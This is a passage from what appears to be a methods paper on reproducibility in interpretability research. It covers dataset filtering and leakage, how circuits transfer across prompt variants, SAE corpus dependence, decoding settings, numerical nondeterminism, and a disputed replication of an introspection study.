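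The filter can also change which of two circuits scores higher. Suppose a second model answers 950 of the same prompts correctly, and its circuit matches the model on 800 of those and on 10 of the other 50. The second circuit scores lower than the first after filtering (84% against 90%) but higher over all the prompts (81% against 64%).

Filters can introduce unintended differences between the groups being compared. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) sorts a model's answers by a reward between −1 and 3, counting those with at least 2.0 as good reasoning and those with at most 0.5 as bad. Answers of both kinds must have at least 30 tokens and pass a check for repetitive or broken text. The final set has 1,000 answers of each kind. The paper reports their median lengths, 1,211 words for good answers and 453 for bad ones, so readers can see that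 a feature separating the two groups might respond to length and not to the quality of the reasoning.

The cutoffs also leave out every answer with a reward between 0.5 and 2.0, which probably makes the groups easier to separate than they would be in ordinary use. Another filter removes text with non-ASCII characters, mainly to exclude Chinese. A strict version could also remove English answers that contain "π" or "≤", so it helps to state the exact rule.

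Researchers who select examples by a score can test whether the selection made a difference. *Genesis Steering* (2026) ranks examples by how likely they are to resemble the model's training data, and builds steering vectors from the top or bottom 128 on each side of the contrast. It compares these vectors with ten built from random subsets of the same size and one built from the whole pool. On one model, all the vectors scored between 0.983 and 1.000 at controlling refusals of harmless requests, so the selection made almost no difference. Without those comparisons, a score near 1 would have looked like evidence for the selection method.

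### Keeping discovery and test data apart

Researchers who search for important components will pick some that only look important on the prompts they used. Suppose 1,000 components have no effect, but noise gives their measured effects a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The ten with the largest measured effects will average about 0.27 logits on the prompts used to select them, but about zero on new prompts. Researchers who tested the ten on the original prompts would mistake this noise for a real effect.

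Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the choices under test. In templated data, the simplest cause is repeated prompts. A generator with five templates and ten names can produce 5 × 10 × 9 = 450 different prompts with two names each. If researchers randomly draw 200 prompts for discovery and another 200 for testing, with repeats allowed, about 36% of the test prompts will also be in the discovery set. Removing the duplicates helps, but the remaining test prompts still use the same templates and names. A test on new templates is harder and usually more informative.

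Leakage can also occur when researchers compute the mean activations for an ablation on the test prompts, or choose a layer or steering strength by its test score. *Query Circuits* (2025), a less obvious case, tries to explain a model's answer to a single prompt. It finds that a circuit discovered on the prompt itself may fail while one discovered on a paraphrase succeeds, so it tries circuits from several paraphrases and keeps the one that scores best on the original prompt. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain that one prompt, but the score is not held-out evidence, because it was used to choose the circuit.

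An SAE trained on test questions can introduce leakage into later studies. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and listed the number from each source. Three of the sources are medical subjects from the widely used MMLU benchmark, with 173, 265 and 272 questions. Those are the sizes of MMLU's test sets for these subjects, so anyone who uses the SAEs to study how a model answers those test questions is working with text the SAEs were trained on. According to the same list, about 94% of the "medical text" came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions.

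It helps to have three separate datasets, one for finding candidate circuits, one for choosing between them and one for the final test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) keeps its discovery prompts separate from its evaluation prompts and tests whether the more faithful of two circuits also performs the task better on held-out data. Often the more faithful circuit performs worse. For one discovery method, tested with zero ablation, it scored an average of 11.75 percentage points lower in these misranked pairs. Separate data exposed the problem but didn't prevent it, because the choice of circuit also depends on the metric.

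### How much a circuit depends on its prompts

Testing a circuit on held-out prompts of the same kind can't establish whether it works on other versions of the task. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks, with 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts each. Some variants differ in syntax, others in complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than a noise level estimated by bootstrap resampling.

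| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overall, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, but this mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Sequence completion had no failures, so researchers can't assume that every change of wording matters.

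Rai and colleagues also mixed two different tasks in one dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. The mixed circuit shared 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness on a varied dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of it. Reporting the score for each template separately won't show whether it does, since the mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but testing circuits from one template on another might.

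In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found an even sharper divide in GPT-2 small. They studied subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb, and found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts' templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. They argue that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task, because a task can have countless templates.

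But low overlap between circuits doesn't prove they compute different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* grouped inputs by frequency and also got circuits with different edges. The circuits still worked well on each other's inputs, and a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in models above 70 million parameters. Even repeated searches within one frequency group returned different edges. This objection applies to studies that compare only edges. It is weaker against Rai and colleagues because they tested whether circuits transfer, and their variants changed the prompt's structure, which may matter more than frequency.

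A comparison between datasets therefore needs a baseline from a single dataset. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for models that rate text. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found after rewording the instruction had a 74.9% edge overlap with the original. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording the instruction thus changed the circuit no more than drawing new examples did, though a reader who saw only the 74.9% might have attributed the remaining difference to the wording.

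### What a neuron or feature seems to mean

A neuron can appear to represent different things in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for sentences that strongly activated single neurons in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and many of those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

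Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with randomly chosen neurons and four corpora. Two annotators looked at the top ten sentences for a neuron in one corpus and noted any pattern. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The sample was small, with five to eight sets of neuron sentences per corpus, and the annotators knew which corpus they were reading.

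Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each one shows only part of a neuron's range. Similar sentences also lie close together in that space, so the top sentences may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Unusual sentences made this worse, with the most atypical 1% of the Quora questions supplying 48% of all the top examples, but the illusion persisted without them.

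Bolukbasi and colleagues found that for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as activation increased in all four corpora. That is far more often than chance would produce, so they don't conclude that neurons are meaningless. But finding such a relationship requires more than one corpus, and they recommend testing every interpretation on several. Two of their corpora came from Wikipedia and still produced different patterns, so describing the data as "text from Wikipedia" would not have identified either one.

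Later work shows some ways to disclose where a feature's examples came from that take little effort. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts how many parts of the Pile supplied the top examples for each neuron it studied, and finds at least two for each. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that, for one feature, it searched the first 10,000 conversations of a public chat corpus and tested the feature's description on 8 top examples and 16 spread over the feature's range. The first 10,000 may not be representative, but another team can find the same conversations.

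The corpus also determines which features an SAE learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, compares two SAEs trained with identical settings on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on conversations and the other on the Pile. The table gives the share of activation variance that each SAE explained.

| Training data | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
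|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The difference was larger for the concept of refusal. Earlier work had found a direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses a request. One feature from the conversation SAE approximated this direction about as well as 32 features from the Pile SAE. A researcher who had only the Pile SAE might have concluded that the model has no clear refusal feature. Training on conversations mattered more than using the chat model's activations, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations from conversations also did better than the Pile SAE.

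*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) suggests a reason. It finds that SAE features centre on the most common short token sequences in the training text, and that SAEs reconstruct frequent sequences more accurately. Refusals are rare in web text, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little from a refusal feature.

O'Neill and colleagues found similar benefits in medicine. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The training text may not account for the whole difference, because another team trained Gemma Scope using its own procedure. The Qwen comparison avoids this problem, but it used only one SAE per corpus.

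Training only one SAE per corpus is a serious limitation, because two SAEs can differ even when trained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that the popular TopK design depended on the seed more than older designs did. If two TopK SAEs trained on different corpora share few features, the seed may therefore explain more of the difference than the corpora do.

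Cho and colleagues tested whether the corpus affects this instability. For Pythia 2.8B, runs with two different seeds shared 29% of their features when the training text was the model's own output, and 13% when it was FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's training data. For Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%. The choice of model made a larger difference than the corpus, but each figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

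Papers should name the corpus used to train an SAE, even when it seems a poor match for the model. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen3 models on a sample of the text used to train SmolLM2, a different model. It names the dataset, the tokenizer procedure and the training library, so a reader who doubts one of the SAE features can repeat the training on other text.

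### Contrast pairs and where a steering vector works

Researchers often build a steering vector from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), both inputs contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that matches the target behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. The vector comes from the difference between their activations. If the matching answer were always "A", the vector might encode the letter instead of the behaviour, so a paper should report how often each letter is the matching answer.

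*CircuitSteer* (2026) tests the effect of changing only the contrast prompts. It builds a steering vector from a circuit of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. On a toxicity task, replacing the contrast prompts with unrelated web text changed almost all of the circuit's edges (an overlap of 0.07), but the vector stayed fairly similar (a cosine similarity of at least 0.60) and still worked. A stable vector therefore doesn't show that the circuit behind it is stable. On a sycophancy task, where the prompts are multiple-choice questions, the same replacement removed the steering effect entirely. Because the web text didn't share the multiple-choice format, the method could not separate features for sycophancy from features for multiple-choice questions.

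Vectors for the same purpose can also differ between datasets. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors from two question sets and from the pooled data were similar, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.91. A vector from a third question set, BBH, resembled none of them. But it came from layer 3, and the other vectors that failed to align also came from very early layers, so the mismatch may be due to the layer. If the paper had listed only the datasets, readers could have wrongly attributed the mismatch to them.

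A steering vector may also fail on inputs unlike its contrast pairs. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) tested vectors for nine behaviours on 540 synthetic questions of a new kind and found that the vectors made no obvious difference. For this reason, Lan and colleagues recommend evaluating steering on diverse benchmarks. At a minimum, a paper should report whether its test questions have the same source and format as the contrast pairs.

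### Datasheets and Croissant

Two general standards exist for documenting datasets. Gebru and colleagues proposed the first in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), inspired by the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet is written for human readers and answers questions about why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Many of the questions concern people, such as whether they consented to the use of their data.

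Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, version, licence and files, with checksums for detecting whether a file has changed. It also describes the fields in each record and can mark the splits, so that a program can load the data without custom code.

Datasheets and Croissant are useful for a large corpus but don't fit a set of 200 templated prompts very well. Most of a datasheet's questions about people don't apply to invented sentences about Mary and John. Authors can describe a generator and its filters under the questions on collection and cleaning, but those questions don't call for the details that matter most here, such as how a corrupted prompt differs from its clean partner or which tokenizer was used to choose the names. In Croissant, authors can describe one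 column of clean prompts and another of corrupted ones, and add text about anything else. But a Croissant file can be valid even if it omits why the researchers paired the prompts as they did, or that they removed a third of them because the model got them wrong.

For a small set, a short record like this invented one is more useful:

- **Source:** Our script `make_prompts.py`, at the tagged release, with seed 7. MIT licence.
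- **Content:** Eight templates and 40 names. Each name is one token in GPT-2's tokenizer, including the space before it.
- **Pairs:** The corrupted prompt replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name. Both prompts have the same number of tokens.
- **Filters:** The script produced 300 pairs. We removed 12 duplicates and 88 pairs whose clean prompt the model got wrong, which left 200. The removed pairs are in a separate file.
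- **Splits:** Templates 1–5 for discovery (125 pairs) and 6–8 for testing (75 pairs).

The description of the data fits in a small part of the appendix, and adding a Croissant file takes little effort if the data are on a platform that generates one automatically. The prompts themselves are the most important item to include. Two hundred pairs take up very little space, and a file containing them means another team doesn't have to rely on the script producing the same output with newer versions of its libraries.

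### Data that researchers cannot release

Data such as users' conversations, medical records, copyrighted books or prompts that make models produce dangerous instructions may have to stay private. Data can also become unavailable after publication. For example, the creators of the Toronto BookCorpus, which supplied the novels for the BERT study, no longer distribute it.

Researchers who can't release their data can still release the procedure, with the filters, the counts and a few redacted or invented examples. Another team could then attempt a replication on similar data, though it couldn't reproduce the original numbers. A checksum of the private file would let anyone who later gets access confirm that it is the same file. If researchers release activations in place of text, an attacker might be able to recover the text from them.

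When the data is private, the most useful addition is a public substitute, with the main result reported on both datasets. If a circuit scores 85% on private conversations and 83% on public ones, outsiders can check the 83% and have some reason to believe the 85%. If it scores 50% on the public ones, readers have to take the private result on trust, and the paper should say so.

The missing data often belong to the model's developer, not the paper's authors. Meta, for example, doesn't disclose the training data of its Llama models, so researchers can't train an SAE on the same text. Cho and colleagues gave each model only the marker that starts a text and let it generate text freely, usually producing around 100 million tokens. They treat this output as a sample of what the model learned, but in all five models they compared, SAEs trained on the Pile were slightly more stable across seeds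 than SAEs trained on the model's own output. By that measure, ordinary web text is an adequate substitute, and another team can download it without repeating the generation.

The case for withholding harmful prompts is strongest when they still work against current models. Researchers can give vetted teams access to the prompts and publish the harmless half of each contrast pair, along with the categories of harm and the number of prompts in each category. They can also ask an independent team with access to rerun the main experiment, and report that team's results in the paper.

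## Stating how text was generated

A paper that evaluates generated text has to report its decoding settings as well as its data. These settings determine how the model's scores become tokens, so two teams using different settings can get different text from the same model and prompts. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the text.

Some measurements, such as Wang and colleagues' logit differences on IOI, involve no decoding. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model both with and without decoding. They added vectors for particular languages to the model's activations to try to improve its answers to questions about local culture. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the prompt, so temperature made no difference.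 For short-answer questions, the model generated up to 32 tokens, so its score depended on the decoding method.

Decoding also matters when researchers record activations while a model processes its own output, because different text produces different activations. In studies of written reasoning, one changed word near the start can lead to a different argument and answer. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving the generated text and feeding it back to the model as fixed input, a procedure called teacher forcing. Anyone with the saved text can then repeat the activation measurements without generating new text.

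### From scores to tokens

To sample a token, the software divides every logit z by a temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures give the most likely token more probability, and higher ones spread probability more evenly across tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is often called temperature zero.

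Suppose the answer can only be one of two tokens, and steering moves the target token's logit from 0.2 below its rival's to 0.2 above it. The formula then reduces to P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/T)), where the gap is the target's logit minus its rival's.

| Decoding | Target answer before steering | Target answer after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 27% | 73% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
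| Temperature 1 | 45% | 55% |
| Temperature 2 | 48% | 52% |

Every row describes the same change inside the model, but a paper that used greedy decoding could report that steering raised the behaviour's frequency from 0% to 100%, while one that sampled at temperature 1 would report an increase of 10 percentage points.

Greedy decoding can also hide an effect. If steering moves the gap from −3 to −0.2, the target answer's probability at temperature 1 rises from 5% to 45%, but greedy decoding gives the other answer both before and after steering.

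Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a top-p of 0.8 keeps the first two, which then have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. These settings can hide the effect of steering, because an intervention may raise a rare word's probability without making the word likely. If the probability rises from 1% to 9% and a single other token has the remaining 91%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the word every time, and the paper would report no effect.

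The other settings need less explanation:

- **Length limit:** the largest number of tokens the model may write.
- **Stopping rule:** what ends a reply before the limit, such as an end marker or a blank line.
- **Seed:** the starting value for the random-number generator. It makes sampling repeatable in principle, but one seed still gives only one draw per prompt.
- **Number of samples:** how many replies the researchers generated for each prompt.
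- **System prompt:** instructions placed before the user's message.
- **Chat template:** the markers and fixed text that turn a conversation into a single sequence of tokens.

"We used the default template" can be ambiguous. Qwen2.5's template adds a system prompt if the researcher doesn't supply one, and Llama 3.2's template can insert the current date, so the model's input may change from one day to the next. Saving the final token sequence for one example avoids the ambiguity.

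The length limit can matter more than everything else on the list. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, and changed only this limit.

| Length limit (tokens) | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

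When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them, and accuracy was 8.4%. A steering vector that only made replies longer could therefore appear to damage mathematical ability. To rule this out, researchers can report the share of replies that reached the limit, with and without steering.

Papers should also state the rule used to extract the final answer from a reply. Verma scored the same set of saved replies with three such rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

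### Greedy decoding or sampling

Al Ghussin and colleagues argue for greedy decoding because steering acts directly on the activations, so random sampling could obscure whether the vector or chance changed a score. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used it in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* to compare steered sentences with the originals. They steered verb tense and aspect (for example, whether an action is complete or ongoing) in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. If the model writes "she drives" without the vector and "she drove" with it, and everything else is the same, the vector caused the change.

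The argument for sampling is that people usually use chat models with some randomness, and a single greedy reply doesn't show how the model's other replies are distributed. If a steering vector reduced harmful replies from 40% to 5%, greedy decoding could miss the improvement by producing a harmless reply both with and without the vector. Greedy decoding also tends to produce repetition, even in unsteered models. Klerings and colleagues count highly repetitive output as a failure, so their best success rates for tense on open-ended sentences, 94% and 96%, might have been different with sampling.

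*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison. Its method, USteer, adjusts activations at each step in the direction that raises the model's confidence in its top token. The paper tests USteer with Llama 3.2 1B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset. The sampled scores below are averages over five seeds.

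| Temperature | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with USteer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 50.94% | 54.05% | 3.11 |
| 0.2 | 50.38% | 53.55% | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 50.22% | 52.22% | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 47.83% | 50.37% | 2.54 |
| 1.0 | 45.44% | 48.78% | 3.34 |

The gain holds at every temperature, so in this case it does not depend on greedy decoding. But the steered and unsteered models still have to be compared at the same temperature, because the steered model at temperature 1 scored lower than the unsteered model with greedy decoding.

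The greedy row also helps to rule out the explanation that USteer works like a lower temperature. Both push the model towards its top token, and without steering, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised accuracy by 4.94 points, more than USteer added at any setting. With only the row for temperature 1, we might suspect that USteer's gain came from the same effect. But temperature can't change which token has the highest score, so it can't explain a gain under greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues varied the temperature for only one small model and one dataset, and open-ended writing may behave differently.

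Other papers use different settings for different benchmarks. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) samples at temperature 1 to test personality traits such as sycophancy, and uses greedy decoding for truthfulness, concepts and instruction-following. This mixture is defensible because the personality test has 20 questions per trait with ten replies to each, and greedy decoding would make the ten replies nearly identical. But readers shouldn't compare the size of the personality effects with the size of the others. The paper lists the temperature for each benchmark in a short table, along with the length limits, which is enough to prevent that mistake.

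Their personality score also averages only replies that a judge model rated above 40 out of 100 for coherence. Higher temperatures and stronger steering tend to make text less coherent, so the filter may remove more replies in some conditions than in others. Readers need to know how many replies remained.

For claims about how a model behaves in use, sampling at a realistic temperature seems the better method for the main result, with greedy decoding as a check. Sampling takes more compute because each prompt needs several replies, and the paper then has to report how much they vary. When the behaviour is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", researchers don't need either method. They can read the two tokens' probabilities from the model and report the exact change, such as from 45% to 55%.

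### Why greedy decoding may not repeat

Greedy decoding often doesn't produce the same text every time, even though it has no random step. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common for running language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, the 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

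A graphics processor (GPU) adds up thousands of rounded numbers to compute each activation, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order may change with the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) or with the type or number of GPUs. The differences are usually harmless, but if two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which token ranks first, and all the text after that point may change too. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" scored 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "know" scored 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

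They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
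|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The abstract describes the largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, as "up to 9% variation". This understates the spread, because the best and worst of 12 results with that standard deviation must be at least 17 points apart. The benchmark's small size explains part of this, since 9.15 points is less than three problems, and the same model varied by only about one point on MATH500. Long reasoning also gives small differences more chances to change a token. On AIME, the length of the reasoning model's reply to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across set-ups, compared with about 200 for the chat model.

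Number format can change the text even on a single machine. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format that is more precise but covers a smaller range. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and benchmark. A 1.1-billion-parameter model gave different replies to 59 of 100 maths problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the replies first differed.

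Text can differ without changing the result. When Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B programming problems, only 26.2% of its programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. On maths problems, however, 19% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes can cancel out in the average, so accuracy can stay stable even when different examples succeed. This matters for interpretability researchers who choose a few successes and failures to study in detail.

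Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on fixed text one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32, changing only the batch size. They compared the top token at 32,640 positions. It changed at 320 positions (about 1%) in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing, so the batch size was responsible. If each token in a reply had an independent 1% chance of changing, 87% of 200-token replies would differ somewhere.

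Checking repeatability at only one text length can miss the effects of batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, for one model in BF16, batching changed nothing when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, it changed more than half of the gaps between the top two tokens in batches of 8 and 16, but none in batches of 32.

Their figures also apply to measurements without decoding. In BF16, batching moved the gap between the top two logits by 0.375 or more at about one position in a thousand. An average over hundreds of IOI prompts should barely change. But researchers who report that an ablation shifted the logit difference by 0.1 on a single prompt should use FP32, or at least run both versions of the prompt at the same batch size.

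Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars, or using greedy decoding in FP32. FP32 needs more memory and time, so they also offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. Computing only part of the model in FP32 doesn't always help. Du and colleagues recomputed only the model's final step in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied, which made the BF16 and FP16 replies agree more often. But extending FP32 to earlier layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%.

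Because of these effects, greedy decoding isolates the intervention only if the steered and unsteered runs also share the same hardware, number format and batch size. Even then, adding any vector may change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Al Ghussin and colleagues checked for this by adding random vectors at the same layers. The random vectors changed accuracy very little on average, while the language vectors had larger effects, some of them harmful. The random vectors had length 1, so the comparison is fair only if the language vectors were about as long.

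The check is most useful when the gain is small. With greedy decoding, USteer raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AQuA from 54.72% to 55.12%. AQuA has 254 algebra questions, so this is one extra correct answer, and changing the batch size might change accuracy by as much. The much larger gain on CommonsenseQA, repeated over five seeds at each of four temperatures, is better evidence that the method works.

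### Which model and which software

A paper should give a model's revision as well as its name, because developers can replace the files behind a name on a public model hub. The revision is usually a short code that the hub assigns to each version. The paper should also give the tokenizer's revision, because a different tokenizer or chat template changes the model's input. For a model available only through a company's service, the best substitute is the full version name and the dates of the experiments.

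The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can also change results. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which Pape and colleagues compared five engines using the same weights, prompts, decoding settings, number format and hardware. One reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points. Some of the difference came from the engines' default settings, which researchers can correct once they know about them, and some came from rounding. The survey also covered 9,018 papers that used locally run language models. Only about 36% of those that released no code named the engine. Verma found that even within one engine, changing the software that computes attention altered the text for 39–55% of prompts.

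Some interpretability libraries rewrite a model's weights when they load it. The rewritten model makes the same predictions, apart from rounding, but its activations have different values. One common change is to normalisation, which rescales activations and then multiplies each one by a learned number. A library can move that multiplication into the next layer's weights. Suppose the rescaled activation is 0.5, the learned number is 2 and the next weight is 3. In the original model, the activation after normalisation is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the next layer computes 1 × 3 = 3. In the rewritten model, the activation stays at 0.5, the weight becomes 6, and the next layer still computes 0.5 × 6 = 3.

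If a researcher steers by adding 1 to that activation, the original model computes (1 + 1) × 3 = 6 and the rewritten one computes (0.5 + 1) × 6 = 9. The same steering strength therefore has twice the effect in the rewritten model, raising the output by 6 instead of 3. Al Ghussin and colleagues computed their language vectors from activations after normalisation, so anyone repeating the work with a rewritten model could get different vectors.

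A library may also shift all the logits for a given input by the same amount. This leaves probabilities and logit differences unchanged, but it changes any single logit that a paper reports. TransformerLens, a popular library for this research, can make both changes when it loads a model, and its long-standing loading function does so by default. One sentence in the paper is enough to report whether these changes were made.

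All of this fits into a short record, such as this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revision a09a354; tokenizer from the same revision |
| Input | The model's own chat template, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."; full token sequences in the released data |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1, no top-k; 10 replies per prompt, seeds 0–9; greedy results in the appendix |
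| Length | Up to 512 tokens, or until the end marker; 1.2% of unsteered and 1.9% of steered replies reached the limit |
| Computation | BF16, batches of 16, one A100 GPU; same batches with and without steering |
| Software | Library versions in the released lock file; weights loaded without rewriting |

A study that reads logits from GPT-2 small needs to report only the first two and last two rows of the table. A study of long written reasoning needs to report all six. It should also release the generated text, because another team may be unable to reproduce it even with every setting in the table.

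### A failed replication where several things changed

A failed replication is hard to interpret when its settings differ from the original's, as a dispute over whether language models can detect changes to their own activations shows. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for a concept by recording a model's activations on text that expressed it and subtracting the activations on a control text. He then added the vector to the model's activations while telling the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In one example, after he added a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

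Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025) presented Lindsey's work on whether models can detect concepts injected into them. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. He used temperature 1 for experiments with repeated trials and temperature 0 for the example conversations in the figures, so the examples and the 20% figure come from different sampling settings.

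In one attempt, posted on an online forum in 2026, the author tested Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public weights, and got no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 without one. The model wrote coherent text but didn't mention the concept when injections were weak, and named the concept but wrote nonsense when they were strong. The author tentatively concluded that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains its models and is not a general property of large chat models.

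Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same Llama model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and did find the effect. The three studies differ in almost every setting that matters.

| | Lindsey | Forum post | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B, compressed to 8-bit numbers | Llama 3.1 405B (and a large Qwen3 model) |
| Concepts | 50 | 2 | 821 |
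| Layers | Best was about two-thirds of the way through | 84 of 126; also 70, 90 and 100 | Eight, labelled L20 to L90 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1 | Not given in the text of the post | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20, fixed seed |
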